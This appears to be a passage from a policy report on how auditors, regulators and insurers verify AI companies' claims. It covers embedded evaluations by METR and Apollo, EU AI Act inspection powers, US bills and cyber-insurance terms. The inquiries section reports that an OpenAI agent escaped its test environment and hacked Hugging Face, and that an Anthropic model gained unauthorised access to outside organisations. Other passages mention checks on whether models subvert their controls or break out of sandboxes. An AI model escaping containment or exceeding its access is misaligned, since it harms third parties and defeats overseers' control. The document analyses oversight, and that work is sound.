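The terms did not always improve over time. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Most of the evidence, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, came from Anthropic. Unlike a redaction, an edit leaves no mark in the text, so the reader's only protection was METR's freedom to withhold approval.

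An operator has its own reason to worry about these arrangements, because protected content can leak from every examiner who holds it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive. To limit what a leak could reveal, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

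In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can still require METR to redact certain kinds of sensitive information.

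### The evidence missing from the November assessment

On 5 November METR published its closest look at Anthropic so far, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that even this team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

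The work had begun two months before the October announcement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the result, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

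Withholding evidence from readers matters more when the evidence is open to interpretation. If an auditor reports that September's log has 1,999,600 entries, readers only have to trust that the auditor counted correctly and reported the number honestly. But much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together. Readers can't see the evidence they would need to form their own view, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

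The evidence that stayed public leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how much the pace of progress changed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated a score combining many benchmarks had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

METR's access revealed how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI research speedup was to a factor of two, which outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. That may well have been true, but it didn't indicate how close the estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below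 two. The company thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

That line mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An operator can mislead in the same way with a coverage figure. "Over 99 per cent" could describe a filter that missed 400 messages or one that missed 19,000, and an auditor who has seen the exact number can object to the rounding without publishing it.

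### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

OpenAI made similar arrangements in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.

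*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's unusually explicit terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could follow up on the remark but could not publish it on that basis alone. It could ask OpenAI to confirm the information, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. The rule is probably useful to outsiders mainly because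 this disclosure would make refusing awkward for OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot, so Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Because Apollo could disclose this, readers will know that limited access is one possible reason if its final reports contain no alarming findings.

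In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Several other researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the promise, but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and whose role looks to him like contract work.

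### Is the examiner independent?

Good access is of little use if the auditor is reluctant to report what it finds. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

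Gyges' most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR's record partly answers this objection. It publicly reported that Anthropic's February report didn't support its own conclusion, and that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold without saying so. An examiner serving Anthropic's interests would probably not have published either finding. But nobody can know what an examiner without these ties would have written from the same evidence.

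METR is arguably more financially independent than an accounting firm, which the operator pays for its SOC 2 report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges replies that tokens are worth cash. METR used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data for the assessment, which makes them more like a working expense than a fee. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a RAND programme, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges acknowledges there is no proof that anyone intended the money for METR when it went to RAND.

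METR is also small, with about 35 people to Anthropic's thousands, according to Gyges. Anthropic has since brought in other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That could solve the staffing problem but make the independence problem worse, because Accenture would have a lot to lose by offending Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

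The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Ending it would be embarrassing after such a public announcement, but Anthropic has no legal duty to continue. Gyges is right that bank supervisors have powers METR lacks, and a contract that a company can decline to renew won't supply them. METR is therefore a poor substitute for a regulator, but the objection is weaker against using its reports as evidence, because readers who know about METR's ties to Anthropic can allow for them.

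Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would apply to any auditor: disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

A different kind of safeguard is to publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge the auditor, as Cotra (2026) proposes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and was not replying to Gyges. Cotra argues that external scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators had to show their evidence and methods, a company would find it much harder to get away with hiring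 an overly friendly evaluator.

Six weeks after Cotra's essay appeared, METR published an assessment without most of its best evidence. This safeguard is weakest where the company's secrets are most valuable, which is also where readers most need it. Cotra adds that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are currently too vague to verify cleanly. The chat agent operator's September claim is easier to check because it is precise enough that a second auditor could repeat the count and should get the same number. A second count would address doubts about the first auditor's independence without requiring the operator to publish any messages.

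### What an auditor needs from the operator

An operator that expects regular audits can build a verification interface, a defined set of questions that outsiders may put to its evidence, with a fixed form for the answers. For the September claim, an auditor would need the interface to provide:

- a complete list of the messages sent, which the operator commits to before the auditor draws a sample, and a count from another company to compare it with
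- direct queries on the original records, in place of an export prepared by the operator's staff
- the hash of the filter program on each live server, with a dated record of every change
- a way to send test messages that the operator can't distinguish from real ones
- interviews with the staff who ran the system, with a rule like Apollo's for what the auditor may publish from them
- a sealed copy of everything the auditor examined, so that a second auditor can check the conclusion against the same material.

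Some of this material will be too sensitive for the auditor to take away. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise or analyse it for them. An auditor who relies on a summary has to trust whatever wrote it, and should at least be able to check parts of it against the original. Secure hardware may eventually let an auditor run tests on material without either side having to hand it over.

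A good audit requires more than access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. For example, an auditor who can query every log but has never seen a filter fail may not know what to look for.

The two sides should settle the publication terms before the auditor sees anything. The operator can list the categories it may redact, such as the filter's rules and customers' names, and agree to mark each redaction where it occurs. The auditor needs the right to say whether a redaction affects the conclusion, and to report any request that the operator refused. They can also agree that the auditor may publish the number of messages the filter didn't check and the times of any outage, whatever these turn out to be. If they waited until the auditor had found, say, 400 unchecked messages,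 the operator would have a strong incentive to argue that the number is confidential.

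## Regulators: powers to inspect and duties to keep secrets

A regulator can often demand material that an auditor would see only if the operator agreed. In the September example, a data-protection authority working under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can order the operator to hand over information, enter its premises and obtain the personal data the authority needs for its work, including all two million messages if necessary.

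An authority should often ask for less than the messages themselves. They contain customers' addresses and card numbers, which could be stolen from a government server, and officials would need time to read them. If the authority only wants to know whether the filter checked every message, comparing the filter's log with the chat platform's message count is quicker and exposes nobody's data. If the comparison shows that 400 messages skipped the filter, reading makes more sense, but the authority needs to read only those 400.

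Secrecy laws usually bind a regulator's officials, so after seeing the evidence they may know exactly why a claim is false but be able to publish little more than their conclusion. The public then has to trust the regulator, much as readers of a redacted audit report have to trust the auditor.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes AI systems, such as chat agents, from general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build many different systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most of the systems.

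Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the documentation that a model's developer has to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that withholds access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

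*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out what the European Commission can ask for in an evaluation: source code, weights, access to the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. METR had less access than this at Anthropic, and had it only because Anthropic agreed.

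The Commission can order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps their test questions secret. This leaves a gap in the developer's logs, so the developer should keep a copy of the order if it may later have to show someone else that its logs are complete.

Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared ownership, staff or resources. An evaluator that had recently worked inside a developer's offices would face questions about its independence, but the rule does not automatically exclude it. The AI Office is also seeking experts' views on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

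In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) delays the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also gives the AI Office more power over systems that a developer builds on its own model. Officials can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records, seal them during the inspection and question staff. They can also order the developer to explain its system and to keep any data they need to assess compliance.

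An order to keep data could conflict with a promise of zero data retention, because the operator could no longer delete prompts the order covered. A careful operator therefore writes an exception for legal orders into its promise and states whether it will tell customers when it receives one.

Under Article 74, an authority can see a high-risk system's source code only after tests and document reviews have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The authority must also make a reasoned request, and the code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

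| Power or duty | Who holds it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents about a general-purpose model | Commission | In use |
| Evaluate such a model | Commission or its experts | Available since 2 August 2026 |
| Inspect a developer that builds systems on its own model | AI Office | Added by the July 2026 amendments |
| Read a high-risk system's source code | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Of little use until the high-risk duties apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
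| Keep what they learn confidential | Everyone who applies the Act | In force since August 2025 |

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments took effect on 27 July and did not roll back any duty already in force. These rules would have little effect on the chat agent's operator if it rented its model, because a national authority would supervise its system and an ordinary customer-service agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. The privacy regulator's powers matter more for the September claim.

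### How the EU handles what it learns

Article 78 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires everyone who applies the law to protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. A company that hands over its weights can't easily check that they have done so, for the same reasons that a customer can't easily check a provider's promise to keep no data. The Commission and national governments may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that protect it adequately.

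*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act shares information with fewer parties the more sensitive it is. Authorities can get the technical documentation, companies that build on a model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content. An insurer is in much the same position as the public, because the regulator may hold the log the insurer wants to see but can't freely pass it on.

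An article on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators must meet a "strictly necessary" test that the Act doesn't define, while a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality. This is a real risk, but Article 78 does not itself entitle a company to withhold anything from an authority with the power to demand it.

The European Commission's July rules deal with part of this problem. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require anyone who claims secrecy to justify the claim for each document or part of one, supply a redacted version, and describe each redaction without revealing anything confidential. If they do not, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. These rules cover only proceedings against providers of general-purpose models, so the criticism still applies where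 national authorities supervise other systems.

Secrecy can also hinder a fair defence. Suppose the best evidence against a developer is a cloud company's record of which outside machines a model contacted. The cloud company may not want the developer to read its records, but the developer can't contest records it hasn't seen. Under the July rules, a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file on the developer's behalf. They cannot be the developer's employees, and they cannot tell it what the documents contain. If any of them joins the developer or another company in the same markets within three years of the investigation, they must inform the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the file.

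### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

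Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests to AI developers concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission's first use of its enforcement powers also covered copyright. According to Constantin, one security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Test results alone can't establish whether a model can break out, so the Commission would also need evidence of what the environment can connect to.

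The Commission also wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and the Commission has not concluded that either company broke the law.

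It may not have the power to reach such a conclusion, because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who accepted that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but said it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

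The Act's wording partly supports each side. Article 55 supports the Commission because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the Act places that duty on companies that put models on the market, and an escaped test model may not have reached the market yet. Article 2 keeps testing "in real world conditions" within the Act's scope, but this probably won't help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, which did not include breaking into Hugging Face.

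If Scannell is right, the Commission can inspect the controls on a released model but not the controls on its testing, which are the ones that failed. To check those, it would depend on the companies' cooperation, much as METR does. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the Commission's independent scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about losses of control. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

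### Redactions in California and New York

California and New York rely more on what developers publish about themselves. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its safety documents on grounds such as public safety if it describes and justifies each redaction. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

Suppose a developer blacks out a paragraph about how it detects requests for help with weapons and labels the gap "detection method, removed to protect public safety." Readers can judge whether that would be a good reason to remove such a paragraph, but not whether the paragraph was really about detection. An investigator can check the label against the text the developer must keep under the five-year rule. This check would be stronger if developers also had to publish a cryptographic commitment to the full text, because an investigator could then tell whether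 the paragraph produced four years later was the original. SB 53 doesn't require this, though it would take almost no work.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, differed slightly from California's law. Developers could redact the public version of their safety protocol, but the attorney general and the state's emergency-services division could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers also had to keep the unredacted copy for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterwards. This was better for models in long use, because California's five years could run out while people still depended on a model. However, the governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

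Earlier drafts in both states would have required regular independent audits. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the bills as they stood in September 2025, reports that California's draft would have required annual audits from 2030. Without audits, the memo argues, the states depend on developers' own statements and on enforcement after something has gone wrong, when the evidence may be weak. But dropping the audits made the laws easier to apply and reduced the risk to trade secrets.

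The same memo describes bills in Illinois and Michigan that kept the annual audit. Auditors would get all the materials they reasonably needed, and developers would have to publish the report within 90 days and show the attorney general an unredacted copy on request. The auditor would also have to identify any part of the developer's safety protocol that was too unclear to check for compliance. This requirement is useful because vague wording could otherwise keep a developer from being found in violation.

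### Four proposals for a federal regulator

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. They differ in how much the regulator would do before a release:

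- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

A fourth proposal is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

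Under the MONITOR Act, a developer couldn't release its model without approval, so it would have a reason to produce convincing evidence. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to gather the evidence and persuade a judge, possibly using material the developer considered secret. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be best able to notice a problem that nobody had thought to ask about, such as a monitor that staff had quietly switched off.

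Existing law provides some secrecy. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn through their work, and agencies can withhold trade secrets from people who request government records. These rules would cover the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators. An unlicensed private evaluator's duty to keep secrets would more likely come from a contract, so a developer would have good reason to care about the evaluator's security as well as its competence.

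### Signed evidence or documents?

Even a regulator with strong powers may receive poor evidence. Tina Morrison, an engineer who spent 17 years in the US federal government, describes this problem in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*. When she regulated healthcare technology, companies submitted test reports as PDFs, and many pasted in screenshots. Morrison says regulators were relying on "social trust" in the companies and had difficulty verifying what the companies had done.

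Morrison now works for EQTYLab, which sells an alternative. Its software uses secure hardware to produce certificates that record what data and code a process used, where it ran and who ran it. In a medical-imaging example, the company verified an AI model's test results without repeating the work or giving the data to an outside auditor. Morrison puts the computing overhead at 10 per cent. She has a commercial interest, but her complaint about screenshots is hard to dispute. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and even an unedited one of the filter's control panel at noon on 14 September would not show a nine-minute outage that afternoon.

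The Commission already uses one of the basic cryptographic tools. Under its July rules, documents sent to it digitally must carry a qualified electronic signature, a kind that EU law recognises, and it treats a document as never received if it can't verify the signature. But signing a screenshot doesn't show that its content is accurate, so a record that the filter's server signed at the time would be better evidence.

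Technical proof saves reading time but requires different expertise. A computer can check a million signatures without help from staff, but somebody still has to read the program behind a certificate and decide whether it does what the company says, and each vendor's system would take time to learn. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, a report by Pisonero Hernández from before August 2026, puts the number of people at the AI Office who were working on AI safety at 40. The Council of the EU's text asks the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, subject to its budget.

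Evidence for a fine also has to withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers. They would probably accept the mathematics of a hash but raise questions such as who held the signing key, whether a backup server kept a separate log, and whether the regulator's expert had tested the right version. A regulator that can't answer these questions in plain language may lose the case even if its evidence is sound.

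Technical evidence is weakest on what people knew, which matters because Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a model's developer only for acting intentionally or negligently. Signed records could prove that 400 messages skipped filter 4.2, but not whether the filter was good enough, or whether a manager knew about the outage before approving the claim that the filter had checked everything. An email or an interview might show what the manager knew. A regulator should therefore ask for signed records to find out what a machine did, and keep using documents and interviews to find out what people knew and whether their decisions were reasonable.

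### What a regulator needs from an interface

The operator could build its interface with three levels, in the order in which a regulator should ask for information. At the first level, the regulator gets counts and dates without a special request, such as how many messages the agent sent in September, how many the filter checked and when the filter was down. A named manager signs these answers, so the regulator knows whom to hold responsible if one is false. At the second level, the regulator states a reason and gets the records of a particular event, with customers' details removed. At the third level, the regulator sees the protected originals, such as the 400 messages or the filter's rules, if the first two levels have left a question unanswered.

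The regulator must be able to skip levels. An operator with full control over the order could use the early levels to delay an investigation. A regulator that suspects deliberate deception may also need to copy the originals before anyone can change them. Like an auditor, the regulator needs a way to send disguised test messages. If it makes the operator stop logging these tests, it should keep its own sealed record of them.

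How long an operator should keep evidence depends on how long the regulator has to act. The European Commission's July rules allow five years to fine a model provider, counted from the conduct or, if it continues, from when it ends. Steps such as a request for information restart the five years, up to a general limit of ten. A developer that deleted everything after five years might destroy evidence it needed for its own defence. But keeping two million private conversations for a decade would be much worse for customers and could break privacy law. The operator can instead keep the counts, the filter's version history and a commitment to the full message list, and delete the messages on its normal schedule unless an incident or a legal order requires it to keep some. It can't recover a deleted message from the commitment, so it needs to notice an outage like September's before it deletes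 those 400 messages.

The operator should prepare the confidential and public versions of anything the regulator may want to publish at the same time, with a short description of each redaction. If the operator and the regulator also agree in advance which facts are never confidential, as an operator and its auditor can, the regulator will be able to publish enough for a buyer or an insurer to act on without releasing any customer's messages.

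## Insurers and procurement teams: relying on a claim in a contract

A regulator can order an operator to hand over evidence, but an insurer or procurement team can only ask for it. Insurers and procurement teams usually have to decide whether to sign before there is any incident to investigate, when the operator has good reason to describe its controls favourably. Their main leverage is that they can refuse. If they do sign, they can make the claim a contract term. For example, the operator could promise that filter 4.2 will check every message and accept a penalty if it doesn't.

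If an operator's claim is false, a contract term makes the operator bear part of the cost, provided that somebody finds out and can prove it, and that the operator still has the money. Insurers and buyers therefore need enough evidence before signing to decide whether to believe the operator, and enough afterwards to enforce the promise.

### Four things an insurer needs to know

Suppose the chat agent's operator applies in March for a year's insurance from 1 April, and states on the form that a filter checks every message the agent sends. The insurer needs to know:

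- whether the statement was true when the operator signed it
- whether the filter keeps running during the policy year
- whether it was running at the moment of a loss
- how many of the insurer's other clients depend on the same filter or model.

The filter may have worked perfectly in March, which would make the application true, and then stopped for nine minutes on 14 September. If the agent sent out a customer's address during those nine minutes, the filter was off when the loss occurred. If the agent sent it an hour later, the filter was running but failed to recognise the address. These two failures may have different consequences under the policy.

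Evidence of how a filter was running is easiest to collect at the time. On the day it signs, the operator can give the insurer a cryptographic commitment to the filter's hash, the settings on its live servers and the previous month's message counts, and reveal those details only if there is a dispute. Without that commitment, the two sides may have to work out a year later what the filter was doing from whatever logs have survived.

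### Travelers v. International Control Services

A 2022 case in Illinois shows what can happen when an insurer relies on a signed statement alone. International Control Services (ICS) was an electronics manufacturer with 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In March 2022, its president applied to Travelers, a large American insurer, for cyber insurance. He also signed a form about the company's use of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

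The law firm Reed Smith (2022) summarises Travelers' complaint. ICS had stated that it required MFA for email, remote access to its network, and access to its servers and other equipment. Travelers issued a $1 million policy that began on 4 April. In May, attackers broke into a server and launched a ransomware attack, apparently the second on ICS in two years. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS was using MFA only on its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, that is, to cancel it as if it had never existed.

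No court decided whether the allegations were true. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that on 26 August the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", and that each agreed to pay its own legal costs. ICS lost its cover for the ransomware attack and for any other claim it might have made under the policy.

If Travelers was right, ICS had working MFA but misstated what it covered. A demonstration of someone logging in through the firewall with a code would have shown that MFA worked there, but not whether it protected the servers. A list of every server with its login settings would have exposed the gap before the policy began, without revealing any of the company's files.

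Relying on signatures can make sense for an insurer, because it then has to investigate only the clients that suffer a loss. The risk falls on the client, which may honestly believe it is insured until it needs to make a claim, and on anyone the client has harmed, who may find that there is no insurer to pay them. Data Center Knowledge's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* suggested that the case could change how insurers treat such statements.

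Lockton, an insurance broker, says in *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* that American law generally allows an insurer to rescind a policy even if the client concealed information unintentionally. The information must matter to the risk the policy covers, but not necessarily to the loss that occurred. An operator that gave its insurer wrong information about its filter could therefore lose its cover for a stolen laptop.

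British law is more lenient. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if a business makes a careless misstatement and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, the insurer can reduce its payment in proportion. An insurer that charged a quarter of the proper premium could pay a quarter of the claim.

It is risky to write "Our filter checks every message" on an insurance application, because a single forgotten outage would make the claim false. It would be safer to say that the filter checked at least 99.9 per cent of messages in each of the past six months, measured against the chat platform's count. This is also more useful to the insurer, because it can check the number.

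### What a check is worth

An insurer can't inspect every control at every applicant, so it has to decide which checks are worth paying for. Take an invented example. Operators without a filter cost the insurer an average of $80,000 a year in claims, and operators with a working filter cost $20,000. The insurer charges a low premium to everyone who claims to have the filter, but a tenth of those claims are false. Each false claim costs the insurer $60,000 more than it expected, so the average over all the operators who make the claim is

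0.1 × ($80,000 − $20,000) = $6,000

A perfect check is therefore worth at most $6,000 per policy to the insurer. If it costs $10,000 per applicant, the insurer is better off without it.

The insurer could instead add $6,000 to everyone's premium. That would cover the false claims, but each honest operator would pay $6,000 a year for other companies' missing filters. Some of those operators would move to an insurer that checks. The share of false claims among the remaining customers would then rise, and the insurer would have to raise the premium again.

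Real checks are worth less than this maximum, so one that catches half of the false claims is worth $3,000. A check is worth even less if the insurer can rescind policies after a loss, as Travelers did, because rescission already avoids some of the cost. The value grows with the size of the policy. If all the losses were a hundred times larger, a perfect check would be worth up to $600,000, enough to pay for a serious audit. For a small operator, the insurer can probably justify only a check that is mostly automatic or whose cost it shares with other insurers and buyers.

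### AI exclusions and AI cover in 2026

Evidence about the filter won't help an operator whose policy excludes AI altogether. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the industry calls this "silent AI" and that insurers are now ending it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording behind most American general-liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

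That phrase is broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that if a building contractor uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job, the exclusion may apply to a later claim. For a company whose product is an AI agent, almost every insurance claim about the product would arise out of generative AI.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions up to 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the large insurers that had filed by April to use the standard forms or their own equivalents. The count doesn't establish the title's claim about thousands of policies, because a filing lets an insurer use the wording but doesn't show how many policies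 contain it. In July, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that insurers were still deciding how broad to make their exclusions.

Other insurers sell cover written specifically for AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now expressly include AI in their main commercial policies, while American insurers still focus on exclusions. In September, the British insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual-property policy, following its competitor Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

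From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will sell a separate AI policy in the United States to businesses that use AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists an AI tool that "fails to operate within established controls" among the events that can trigger a payment. Under this wording, a filter outage could lead the insurer to pay, whereas in the Travelers case the insurer did not pay because a control was missing. Whether the insurer pays depends partly on when the control was working. If the filter worked when the operator applied in March and failed in September, the operator may have a valid claim, but if it had never worked, the insurer may try to rescind the policy. The operator therefore needs proof that the filter worked in March as well as proof of the outage.

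Some insurers may try to monitor the controls themselves. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions, and insure the risk that remains. The insurer could then see directly whether a control was running during the policy. But it could also see a great deal of protected content, and the operator might worry that the insurer would use what it saw to refuse to pay a claim. A monthly report of message counts and outage times would reveal much less and would probably be enough for a claim like the September one.

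An operator may also have to make the same claim to several insurers. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, notes that AI risks still cut across cyber, professional, directors' and general-liability insurance. Each policy can have a differently worded application form. If an operator answers "every message" on one form and "all customer-facing messages" on another, an insurer could later use the inconsistency against it.

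### When many clients share one model

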